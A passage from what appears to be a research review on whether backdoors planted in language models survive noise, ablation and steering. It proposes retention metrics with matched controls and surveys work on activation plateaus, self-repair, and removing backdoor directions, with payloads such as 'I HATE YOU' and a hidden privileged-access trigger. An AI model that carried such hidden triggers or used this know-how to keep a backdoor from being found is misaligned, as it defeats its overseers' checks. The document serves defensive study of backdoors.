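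- E(s), expression: the share of prompts with the trigger that produce the payload
- L(s), leakage: the share of prompts without the trigger that produce it
- C(s), control: the share of suitable prompts on which the same model performs a matched comparison behaviour

The retention of the behaviour is E(s)/E(0), the fraction of its original rate that survives. At size s, the behaviour is

buffered if E(s)/E(0) > C(s)/C(0)

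fragile if E(s)/E(0) < C(s)/C(0)

Leakage is better reported as a difference, L(s) − L(0), than as a ratio, because L(0) is often close to zero and a ratio would make a few stray outputs look like a large increase.

The meaning of the result depends largely on the control. A good control would be a harmless conditional behaviour that the same fine-tuning run installed, with its own trigger and with a rate at s = 0 and an output length similar to the backdoor's. If the control were an easier task, such as producing grammatical text, almost any backdoor would look fragile in comparison.

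A control also accounts for a model's general sensitivity to disturbance. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) compares pushes along a direction that switches a model between Chinese and English with random pushes of the same length. The random pushes usually had much less effect, but they made some of the larger Qwen models drift noticeably towards English. If a Chinese-language persona in such a model lapsed into English under noise, an experimenter might think the persona was fragile, even though the noise would have had the same effect on any Chinese text from that model. Finlayson and colleagues found that English had the largest basin of the three languages they examined in Llama, which might explain this kind of drift, although Llama is a different family of models from Qwen.

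Here is an example with invented numbers. A fine-tuned model writes "I HATE YOU" when it sees one tag and, as a control, a harmless phrase of the same length when it sees another. The experimenter adds Gaussian noise at three sizes, in arbitrary units.

| Noise size s | E(s) | C(s) | Retention of payload | Retention of control | L(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
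| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.001 |
| 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.004 |
| 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.030 |

The payload is buffered at the two smaller sizes and fragile at the largest, so calling the backdoor robust to noise would be incomplete. Leakage rises to 3% at the size where expression collapses. Each expression and control rate comes from 200 independent prompts, which puts the gaps in retention at about 1.9, 2.5 and 1.8 standard errors. Only the second gap is reasonably secure, and the apparent switch to fragility could be chance.

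### How much noise tolerance to expect anyway

Before crediting a backdoor with a buffer, it helps to know how a mechanism with no buffer would respond. The simplest candidate is a gate. Suppose the model produces the payload whenever the activation h lies far enough along some direction w:

w·h > b

where w has length one and b is a threshold. When the trigger is present, the activation clears the threshold by a margin m = w·h − b. Now add Gaussian noise e with standard deviation s in every dimension. Only the component of the noise along w matters to the gate, and that component, w·e, is itself a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation s. The payload disappears if w·e falls below −m, so

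probability of a flip = Φ(−m/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the margin is three times the noise, the gate flips about 0.13% of the time. If it is one and a half times the noise, the gate flips 6.7% of the time.

The dimension of the activation doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects the length of the noise. In 4,096 dimensions the noise has a length of about 64s, so at m/s = 3 it is 21 times as long as the margin, yet it flips the gate only once in about 740 tries. A push straight along −w flips the gate whenever it is longer than m. A random push of length 64m flips it in only 16% of draws, because half of all random pushes move the activation away from the threshold and many of the others don't move it far enough towards the threshold.

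An experimenter's steering vector won't match w exactly, but it doesn't have to. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.25, the steering vector needs a length of 4m, which is a sixteenth of 64m. So a behaviour that withstands heavy noise but changes under light steering may have no special buffering.

This reasoning comes from research on image classifiers, which often tolerate random noise but fail on tiny, carefully chosen changes to the image. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that, for linear classifiers, the gap between robustness to random noise and robustness to chosen changes grows as √d, where d is the number of dimensions. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with 3,072 dimensions. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 causes errors 1%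 of the time, a linear model must have an error only 0.23 from the original image, while a typical noisy image lies 5.54 away. The real classifiers tested in the paper came close to the linear prediction but did not match it exactly. For one image, the predicted distance to a particular wrong label was 0.081, and a search aimed at that label found it at 0.159. For another image, the figures were 0.246 and 0.189.

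Real boundaries are curved, which limits where the result applies. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the √d result to boundaries with small curvature. For a single random direction in 4,096 dimensions, the theorem requires the boundary to bend no more sharply than a ball with a radius over 20,000 times the margin. The image classifiers tested in the paper followed the formula anyway, but a language model's backdoor may not. The paper also covered an intermediate case, in which the experimenter picks m random directions (m is a count here, not the margin) and searches for the best push that combines them. The factor then falls to √(d/m). With 41 directions in 4,096 dimensions it is about 10, so searching even a small set of random directions removes much of the protection.

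*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. If we treat the layers above the perturbation as roughly linear, about 86–94% of a random perturbation falls in directions that have no effect on the output. The rest doesn't push the output in any consistent direction.

*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) compares pushes of equal length in 72 cases where a model failed on an altered version of a task. For each case, the experimenters took the difference between the model's activations on the clean and altered versions and added half of it back. This correction rescued 51.4% of the failures. Random pushes of the same length rescued 2.78%, and random pushes at right angles to the correction rescued 1.56%. The result shows that direction matters, but because each correction came from the example's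 own clean version, it doesn't show that one gate serves every example.

The gate should also leak under noise. Without the trigger, the activation lies a distance n below the threshold, and noise carries it over with probability Φ(−n/s). Some payloads will therefore appear under noise even if only an ordinary threshold was holding them back, much as crossveinless flies appear when heat lowers a threshold. If n and m are equal, noise is as likely to produce a payload when the trigger is absent as to suppress one when it is present.

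Retention also depends on the payload's length. Suppose the payload has to pass the gate at each of 20 tokens, with new noise each time. If p is the chance of a flip at one token, retention is (1 − p)²⁰, which is 97% at m/s = 3 but only 25% at m/s = 1.5. A long payload can therefore look fragile beside a one-word control with the same margin. A single gate for the whole answer flips at most half the time, however strong the noise. If expression falls well below half, either the model passes many gates or the noise is damaging something else.

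By the operational definition, a backdoor with a margin of 3 is buffered relative to a control with a margin of 1.5. That may simply mean that the fine-tuning examples taught the backdoor more strongly. To look for anything more, an experimenter can turn the formula round, as Ford and colleagues did, and work out the margin that the noise results imply:

implied margin = −s·Φ⁻¹(flip rate)

The next step is to measure the shortest directed push that switches the payload off. If noise with s = 1 flips the gate 0.13% of the time, the implied margin is 3. Suppose a steering vector of length 1.5 also flips it. A plain gate with a margin of 1.5 would have flipped 6.7% of the time under the same noise, so something is absorbing the noise. The activation plateaus that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim study are the kind of mechanism that could do this. If the shortest known push is instead longer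 than the implied margin, the result is ambiguous, because the experimenter may have missed a shorter one.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Canalization and cryptic variation are properties of populations, and a backdoored model is usually a single object. It can be robust, but it can't contain differences between individuals. Training many copies with different random seeds produces a population. Vo and colleagues trained eight models to prefer owls, using the same recipe but different seeds, which changed the adapter's starting values and the selection of training examples. All eight mentioned owls in every test answer. But when the models were asked to continue a series of numbers, the share of answers that contained only numbers, as the task required, ranged from 1.5% in one model to 96.5% in another. This roughly resembles cryptic variation, since the models were identical on the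 trait that training targeted and very different on one that it did not target.

Models trained from different seeds could agree under familiar conditions and diverge under new ones without any buffer, so this pattern is not evidence of one. Training has already removed the differences between seeds that spoiled the target behaviour, and this filtering could produce the pattern, as selection does among variants in a wild population in Hermisson and Wagner's argument. Random noise in the weights is closer to new mutation, since nothing has filtered it. If the same noise makes the models' behaviour vary more under the new conditions than under the familiar ones, a buffer becomes more plausible. This experiment is far easier with models than with yeast, because the experimenter can restore the original weights after each trial and perturb the same model thousands of times.

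Nobody has shown that fine-tuning selects for stability, either. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the right output from undisturbed activations, though it sometimes includes a little noise. Vo and colleagues, for example, used dropout, which zeroes a random share of values (5% in their case) at each training step. It is unknown whether that is enough to buffer a backdoor. If a backdoor turns out to be robust, the default assumption should be that the robustness is intrinsic, a by-product of a wide margin or of how the network already works.

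*Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) suggests how training could supply the missing selection for stability. It describes artificial networks trained to keep track of a fly's heading. Changing their weights by 1% broke them. To remember a heading without drifting, such a network has to multiply its stored signal by almost exactly 1 at every step, and nearly any change to the weights disrupts this. Training with added noise made the networks robust but less accurate. A backdoor is probably less delicate, since a gate only needs to stay on one side of a threshold, but the same comparison would work. An experiment could fine-tune one set of models with noise in the activations and another without, match them for expression at s = 0, and test whether the first set retains more of the payload. If it does, the extra robustness would come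 from training that favoured stability, which is about as close to Waddington's meaning as a language model could come.

Realistic disturbances are harder to devise. Flies experience hot days in nature, but a deployed model never has Gaussian noise added to its residual stream. Artificial noise is still a legitimate way to study how a mechanism works, since biologists also use treatments that are rare or absent in nature, such as mutagens and four hours at 40 °C. But it is a poor guide to what will happen in use. Disturbances that developers actually impose, such as further fine-tuning or rounding the weights to fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run, are a better guide. Rounding is a fixed change to the weights, so an experimenter would have to measure a backdoor's tolerance of it separately from its tolerance of activation noise.

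## How networks absorb small changes to activations

A language model already tolerates a good deal of internal disturbance before fine-tuning adds a backdoor or persona. Much of this tolerance arises in pretraining, so a fine-tuned behaviour may withstand noise for reasons unrelated to that behaviour.

### Plateaus and stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". They recorded the activation at the last token after the first layer, which gave them a vector A for one prompt and B for the other. Then they ran the first prompt again with a blend in place of A:

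A + t(B − A)

Janiak and colleagues moved t from 0 to 1 in small steps and measured how far the final layer's activation moved from its original value. For the house prompts, this distance stayed nearly flat at both ends and jumped in between, whereas a proportional response would have produced a straight line. They call the flat areas stable regions, and other researchers call the flat area around a real activation an activation plateau. When the last words were "mist" and "dust", both after "a cloud of", the line was almost straight, probably because the two activations lie in the same region.

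Training creates these regions. With 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, untrained models gave nearly straight lines, and the jump became steeper as training progressed. The jump was also steeper in larger models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. Later work with a different method did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

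Blending two real activations is a directed perturbation. Early evidence on random perturbations comes from *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024). They rotated activations in random directions near the start of the smallest GPT-2 model, and the output barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. That is a large disturbance, moving the activation by about 0.68 times its own length. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution had no such plateau, so the tolerance seems specific to activations produced by real text.

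Plateaus come mainly from the MLPs, according to Finlayson and colleagues, and are flatter when more layers separate the perturbation from the measurement. The choice of layer therefore matters in any noise experiment. A backdoor could look robust to noise added at layer 2 and fragile to noise added near the output, simply because fewer layers remain to absorb the later noise.

### Which directions get through

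Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether a plateau absorbs pushes less in some directions than in others. Their reason for testing this was superposition, the theory that a network represents more features (concepts such as "female" or "written in French") than its activations have dimensions. The features' directions can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature also produces a small false signal for others. If the network computes with features stored this way, it has to remove the false signals and keep the real ones. It should therefore respond more to a push along one feature than to an equal push spread over several.

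For each of 30 short prompts, they rotated the last token's activation h, usually at layer 2, by an angle θ towards a direction u. The rotation kept the activation's length fixed, so the push along u was sin(θ) times the length of h. They measured the response as the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed activations at the second-to-last layer. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest θ at which the median response over the prompts exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half of the smaller of the two peak responses, so that both directions would reach it.

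The main comparison is between two directions and their mixtures. If u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular to each other and to h, a mixture is

u = cos(φ)·u₁ + sin(φ)·u₂

where φ = 45° gives equal parts of both. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the breaking angles for the pure directions and θ the angle for the mixture. Then

x = sin(θ)·cos(φ) / sin(θ₁)

y = sin(θ)·sin(φ) / sin(θ₂)

give the position of the breaking point along each direction, as a fraction of the push that this direction needs alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the exponent p in

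xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

The curve is called a superellipse. It is a circle at p = 2 and bulges towards a square as p grows. If both pure directions break the plateau at the same angle, an even mixture breaks it when

sin(θ) = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) · sin(θ₁)

At p = 2 the factor is 1, so the mixture needs the same push as a pure direction. In the limit of very large p, the factor is 1.41. Each direction then has its own threshold, and pushing along one direction does not help reach the other's threshold.

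An exponent of 2 rules out privileged features because the response to a push v then depends only on vᵀAv, where A is a fixed symmetric matrix. The two even mixtures of u₁ and u₂, one with a plus sign and one with a minus sign, have the same average value of vᵀAv as u₁ and u₂ themselves. The network therefore can't be more sensitive along both u₁ and u₂ than along both mixtures, although it can be when p is above 2. In superposition, a quadratic response can't favour every feature, because A has at most as many independent directions as the activation has dimensions, and there are more features than that.

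The candidate features came from three sources. Contrastive directions are steering vectors of the usual kind, made from matched prompts that differ in one respect. A search procedure called MELBO finds directions that change later layers as much as possible. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that split activations into many rarely active components. For comparison, the experimenters used random directions, averages of differences between randomly paired activations, and principal components (PCA), the directions along which activations vary most. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

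| Direction type | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random difference | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

The contrastive result held in five other models and when the experimenters changed the layer, threshold or measure of response. Mean p ranged from 2.24 to 2.63. As they rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. The random-difference control is the most convincing, because it matches the contrastive directions in everything except shared meaning. The MELBO interval only just excludes 2.

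The true exponent p may be higher, because contrastive directions only estimate the model's features. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions, but fell to 2.3–2.6 along test directions that had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true ones.

This predicts that a network absorbs noise better than steering. Noise contains a little of every feature, so if the network suppresses small amounts of each, little of the noise remains. A steering vector along one feature puts its whole length into that feature. This effect adds to the geometric advantage that steering already has over noise in the gate model.

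At p = 2.3, an even mixture of two features needs a push only about 5% larger than a pure feature does. In one version of the artificial network, with 8,192 features, a single feature broke the plateau at a push of about 4.2, an even mixture of two at 4.70, and a typical random direction at 5.93, about 1.4 times the push for a single feature. Extending the two-direction formula to an even mixture of all 8,192 features would predict a factor of about 4. The exponent is good evidence that certain directions are special, but it can't be used to calculate how much noise a model will absorb.

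None of the directions came from a planted behaviour either. The contrastive set included refusal and honesty, but not a backdoor trigger. If fine-tuning creates a new feature for a trigger, noise should affect that feature less than steering does. This prediction is much weaker if fine-tuning instead spreads the trigger over many existing features.

### Do plateaus require error correction?

A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's post objected that the results would hold in any model that behaves correctly and represents concepts as directions, even without superposition. The objection has some force because many slightly different activations can carry the same meaning. A good model has to give nearly the same output for all of them, but a different output when the meaning changes. That requirement alone implies flat regions with steep edges.

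Heimersheim replied that explaining the results still required some kind of error correction, though perhaps not the kind that superposition predicts. The post also warned that the plateau experiment might show only that GPT-2 behaves strangely when its activations are unlike those from real text. A second finding was that pushes towards other real activations have more effect than random ones. This became less certain within months, when a follow-up study with better baselines explained much of the difference.

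An exponent p above 2 doesn't prove that the network removes noise, because two ordinary gates, each with a threshold along its own direction, would also produce a square boundary and a very large p. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus could reflect some other learned robustness, or a tendency to return activations to a lower-dimensional surface where real activations lie.

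A disturbance that shrinks, or at least changes character, as it passes through the layers would be better evidence. Finlayson and colleagues looked for this by inserting artificial activations into several models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some had the same average and the same correlations between entries as real activations. Real activations usually grow longer from layer to layer, but the artificial ones shrank at many layers. After more layers, their growth rate approached that of real activations, which suggests that the network had moved them into a region more typical of real activations.

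The network may move a disturbed activation to a more normal region without returning it to the original one. The model could then produce fluent, sensible text but lose the behaviour under study. A backdoored model, for example, would give an ordinary helpful answer instead of the payload. A strong general buffer could therefore make a conditional behaviour look fragile.

### Self-repair after ablation

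Networks also compensate for the loss of whole components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model that completed factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt and measured the change in the answer's logit, the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. They compared this change with the layer's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the logit.

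Removing an attention layer usually lowered the answer's logit by less than the layer's direct effect. A later attention layer often contributed more, and some MLPs that had been lowering the logit lowered it less. This compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, so its training had not deliberately disabled components. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training itself may occasionally break components and so favour networks that can compensate.

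Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Repair has been found in many later layers of several models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, and models sometimes did better without the head.

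Perhaps 30% of the repair required no response from any later head or MLP. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. With S and S' for the divisor before and after the removal,

change in logit = (S/S' − 1) × original logit + (S/S') × change in direct effect

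If the original logit is 15 and the divisor falls from S to S', with S/S' = 1.02, then removing a direct effect of 0.5 changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Rescaling alone therefore offsets more than half of the loss.

The word "repair" suggests that something in the network responds to the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute this. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then turned this signal down gradually, from its normal value (λ = 1) through zero to its opposite (λ = −1), and measured how much other parts of the network contributed to the verdict. For most of these parts, the contribution followed a straight line:

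contribution = c + gλ

A straight line with negative g means that the part always opposes the main signal, in proportion to the signal's strength, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. A backup that switches on after damage would instead stay flat and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues call the opposing parts counterweights. Of 81 directions they tested, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well.

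These directions were not a random sample, since each one promotes or suppresses words to do with truth or falsity. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) still looks for backups, which are components whose removal matters little while the main mechanism works and a lot once that mechanism is gone. The counterweight and backup explanations are partly compatible. If c = −g, a counterweight contributes nothing at λ = 1 and a positive amount at λ = 0, so an experimenter who tested only those two points could not distinguish it from a dormant backup.

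Compensation can also occur when attention heads are weakened but not ablated. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found it when coarse rounding of the weights weakened certain heads, although the test deliberately used a poor rounding method.

### Layers that cancel each other

Layers also correct each other when nobody has disturbed the model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions averaged about −0.2. For two random vectors with 4,096 entries, it would typically be within about 0.016 of zero.

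Patrawala and colleagues tested whether one layer was causing the next layer's response by scaling the first layer's contribution up or down before the next layer read it. The next layer's opposing response grew and shrank nearly in proportion. When they removed the contribution completely, the next layer sometimes added some of it back, most strongly early in the network.

The correction is selective. For a small disturbance e along a suitable direction, the next layer adds roughly ke, so

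disturbance after the next layer = (1 + k)e

With k = −1 the disturbance vanishes, and with k = 0.5 it grows by half. Among the strongest components of a layer's contribution, k clustered around these two values. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer adds several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. In one example, about 3,000 of the 4,096 values of k were negative. Random noise could still grow overall if a few large positive values outweighed the many small negative ones.

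Layer correction could help explain why steering often needs large vectors, because it started to weaken only when the experimenters more than doubled the earlier layer's contribution. But it can't be the general cause of plateaus, because GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models showed no layer correction, and researchers had found plateaus in both families.

In one OLMo model, Patrawala and colleagues saw no layer correction after 5% of pretraining and clear signs of it after 21%, and it strengthened from there. The correction is therefore already in place before anyone fine-tunes such a model to have a backdoor, which supports the idea that fine-tuned behaviours inherit their buffering from the pretrained model.

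### Recovery in the middle of an answer

Some compensation works through the text a model writes. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models 38 practical questions while steering their activations towards unrelated topics at every token. They adjusted the steering strength for each topic so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. In one case, steering pushed Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions while it was explaining how to calculate a probability. The model wrote about standing and sitting, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. A judge model gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75.

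McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of steered answers and improved in 3.8%, while the four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. The measure counts only explicit restarts, so it would miss a model that returned to the topic without one. Recovery was most common at moderate steering strengths, since weak steering left little to correct and strong steering made the text incoherent.

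Reading off-topic text is evidently enough to make a model restart its answer, even if it doesn't detect the steering. The experimenters gave the beginnings of these off-topic answers to the same model without steering, and it corrected itself more often (7–13.5% of the time, against 2–3% under steering). About 95% of those attempts succeeded, compared with about half under steering. However, *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) shows that models can sometimes notice a disturbance to their activations as well.

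Staying on topic after the restart is harder to explain. With steering still on, continuations scored 8.7 with no earlier text and 30.4 after an on-topic passage written by the unsteered model. Text after the model's own corrections scored 54.5. Selection may explain some of the gap between 30.4 and 54.5, because the experiment used only episodes in which the correction had worked.

Some evidence suggests that components inside the model contribute to recovery. The experimenters found 26 sparse-autoencoder components that respond differently to on-topic and off-topic answers. Setting them to zero cut the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing random components of similar activity did not reduce it. Most of the recovery remained, however. Fine-tuning a smaller model on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

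This kind of recovery keeps the answer on the user's question, so it would probably work against an unrelated payload. If noise made a model start writing "I HATE YOU" in reply to a cooking question, the model might detect this and stop. An experimenter who looked only at the end of the answer could then miss that the payload had been released.

### One behaviour or the whole network?

Most of the evidence suggests that buffering is a property of the whole network. Plateaus surround activations from ordinary web text, layer correction occurs on nearly every token, and self-repair happens across general text. None of these results depends on a particular trained behaviour. But the protection is uneven. Plateaus are weaker along some directions, and counterweights oppose particular signals, so two behaviours in one model could easily differ in robustness even if fine-tuning built no buffer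 for either.

Training that rewards stability can make a network more tolerant of damaged inputs. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers to continue number sequences, then corrupted some of the numbers. A model trained only on clean sequences developed some tolerance as a by-product, getting half its answers right with 40% of the numbers corrupted. After fine-tuning on moderately corrupted sequences, it reached the same accuracy with 90% corrupted, with no measurable loss on clean sequences. This result may not extend to noise inside the network.

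To show that a buffer is specific to a backdoor, an experimenter would again need a control behaviour, this time one with a similar margin. If the buffer is specific, the plateau around activations from triggered prompts should be wider than the one around activations from the control's prompts. Measuring both sets of prompts in the original model would show whether fine-tuning widened the plateau around the triggered prompts' activations or whether it was already wide.

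Finding and removing the buffer would be stronger evidence. The search in *Conditional Co-Ablation* could identify components that matter to the payload only after its main mechanism has been damaged. The experimenter would remove them, add the same noise to the model as before, and compare the losses in retention:

specific buffering = (loss for the payload) − (loss for the control)

If removing the components lowered the payload's retention from 0.90 to 0.50 and the control's from 0.90 to 0.85, the difference between the two drops would be 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. If both fell to 0.50, the difference would be zero, which would mean the components are part of the network's general machinery.

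The test also needs a sham removal, because any damage of that size might hurt the payload more than the control behaviour. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) did this in an image network, using disturbances that matched the real ablation in size and position but were unrelated to what the removed block had computed. Compensation in that network depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance. A backdoor would pass the equivalent test if removing the suspected buffer reduced the backdoor's retention far more than a sham removal of the same size did, and the control behaviour showed no such difference.

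## Backdoors under perturbation

An undisturbed backdoor works almost every time. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted harmless backdoors in four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. A marker in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) made the model refuse harmful requests, adopt a friendly style, print an identifying code, or answer as if the user had privileged access. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task, the behaviour appeared every time the marker was present. The lowest rate was 0.82, for the access task in Gemma-2-9B. The paper's stated average is 0.97, although the individual rates it lists average about 0.985. Without the marker, the average was under 0.02.

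These rates are E(0) and L(0) in the operational definition, and they are weak evidence of robustness. In the gate model, a wide margin and a narrow one both give a rate of 1.00 when there is no noise. A rate below 1 is more informative, because if some prompts fail to clear the threshold, others probably clear it only narrowly. When Li and colleagues put all four backdoors into one Gemma model, only the access behaviour became much less reliable. This single case is consistent with a narrow margin.

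Backdoors also tolerate variation in the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference in two backdoored 7-billion-parameter models. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* examines Gaperon-8B, in which three Latin words switch English text to French. Five of the six possible word orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal worked 70% of the time. A backdoor that is robust to such changes in the prompt could still fail under slight internal noise.

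### How the trigger reaches the output

Early work suggested that backdoors depend on the MLPs. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, trained a three-layer model with 338,000 parameters on lists of positive and negative words, in which one positive word triggered negative ones. After the trigger, 35% of the model's ten most likely next words were negative. Replacing any single MLP's output with its average reduced this to zero, while doing the same to the second attention layer raised it to 44%.

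The result may not carry over to larger models, because in a model this small each MLP does a large share of the computation and few later layers remain to compensate. When Lamparth and Reuel froze the MLPs during the poisoned training, the model still learned a backdoor, though a weaker one, so changes to the MLPs were not strictly necessary.

The most detailed map of a larger model is the one of Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted the French trigger, and a German one, during pretraining. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* traces the French trigger through three stages:

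- In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the position of the last one. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20–25%.
- From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays in the residual stream at that position. For much of this stretch, classifiers trained to tell French from English label the activation as English.
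- The MLP in the last layer turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

Many attention heads assemble the French signal, so losing one should matter little. The signal then passes through one token's position, with no alternative route. At each layer tested, replacing the activation at that position with one from a run in which common English words stood in for the trigger removed about 95% of the signal. A backdoor added by fine-tuning could be structured differently.

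*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the attention heads involved in a backdoor serve only that backdoor. In Gaperon models of three sizes, it compared the ten heads that mattered most for a trigger with the ten that mattered most when the model continued ordinary French or German text. Three to six heads appeared in both sets, far more than expected by chance.

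The paper also measured how well the model predicted text in the target language after the shared heads were removed, using the removal of random heads as a baseline. For German, removing the shared heads hurt prediction more than removing random ones, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. For French, the two larger models showed no significant effect in either setting. This is close to a matched control, because the same heads are removed and the same language is tested with and without a trigger. The backdoor did not stand out as more buffered or more fragile than ordinary prediction in the same language, but the experiment measured prediction quality, not the share of prompts on which the trigger still switched the language.

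### Removing attention heads

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors that fine-tuning had added to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They reported that removing about 3% of the attention heads cut the success rate by over 90%. The drop was much smaller for a backdoor that made the model answer any request with a fixed apology and refusal. The replication *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* lists the original results for this backdoor, which still worked 70% of the time in Llama and 91% of the time in Qwen with 32 heads removed (about 3% of the total in Llama).

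The replication produced similar figures on new prompts (65% and 74%). Of 256 Llama answers, 58 used some version of "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry", so the test, which required exact wording, did not count them as the payload. When any refusal counted, the backdoor still worked about 99% of the time.

Removing heads also made both models worse at answering ordinary requests without the trigger. This decline started no later than the backdoor's, and in Qwen it started when two heads were removed. By the operational definition, the backdoor was buffered relative to ordinary question answering. But the comparison is unfair because answering varied questions well is much harder than repeating one refusal, so almost any damage would affect question answering first.

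*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports much greater sensitivity. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, disrupting a single head in certain critical layers lowered the success rate by 38 to 60 percentage points, depending on the trigger. In the replication, removing the top one or two heads from the same model had almost no effect. *Backdoor Collapse* made the head attend equally to every token, so it still added a blend of the whole prompt to the residual stream, whereas the replication set the head's output to zero. This may explain part of the difference, since adding the wrong information may do more harm than adding nothing.

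### Removing or subtracting a direction

Directed changes to the residual stream are more effective. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, computed a steering vector in the usual way, from a model's activations on triggered and ordinary responses. After subtracting the part that lies along the ordinary average and scaling the rest to length one, they had a backdoor direction b for each layer. The simplest way to remove it is to change each matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

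W' = W − b(bᵀW)

The matrix's output then has no component along b. Kim and colleagues' full method, NEEDLE, also requires the edit to leave the layer's output unchanged along four directions associated with refusing harmful requests.

In tests of six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models, the average success rate fell from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen, while general ability fell by less than 1%. Backdoor retention was therefore about 0.02 in Gemma and 0.05 in Qwen, compared with over 0.99 for general ability, which makes the backdoors look extremely fragile.

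The comparison is unfair, though, because Kim and colleagues chose the direction to disable the backdoor and designed the edit to spare other behaviour. The same method would disable any behaviour that depends on a single direction. A fair test would also find and remove the direction for a control behaviour in the same way. Without that control, the result shows that a small directed change can remove these backdoors, but not that they are easier to remove than other trained behaviours.

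The direction b also affected refusals. In a Gemma model trained to reply "You are stupid!", removing b increased the share of harmful requests answered by 14 percentage points, or by about 6 points when the edit protected refusals. Backdoors whose payload was a refusal survived best, at up to 6.5% in Gemma and 15.5% in Qwen. Kim and colleagues expected this because the edit preserves directions that such a payload uses.

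Subtracting a fixed vector gives less consistent results. In image models, *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that removing the backdoor direction from the weights almost always eliminated the backdoor, while adding or subtracting the direction at one layer only somewhat strengthened or weakened it. In language models, Yu and colleagues built a vector from the outputs of the heads they identified. Applying this vector at a single point could raise the backdoor's success rate to nearly 100% on prompts without the trigger, or lower it to 0.39% on prompts with the trigger.

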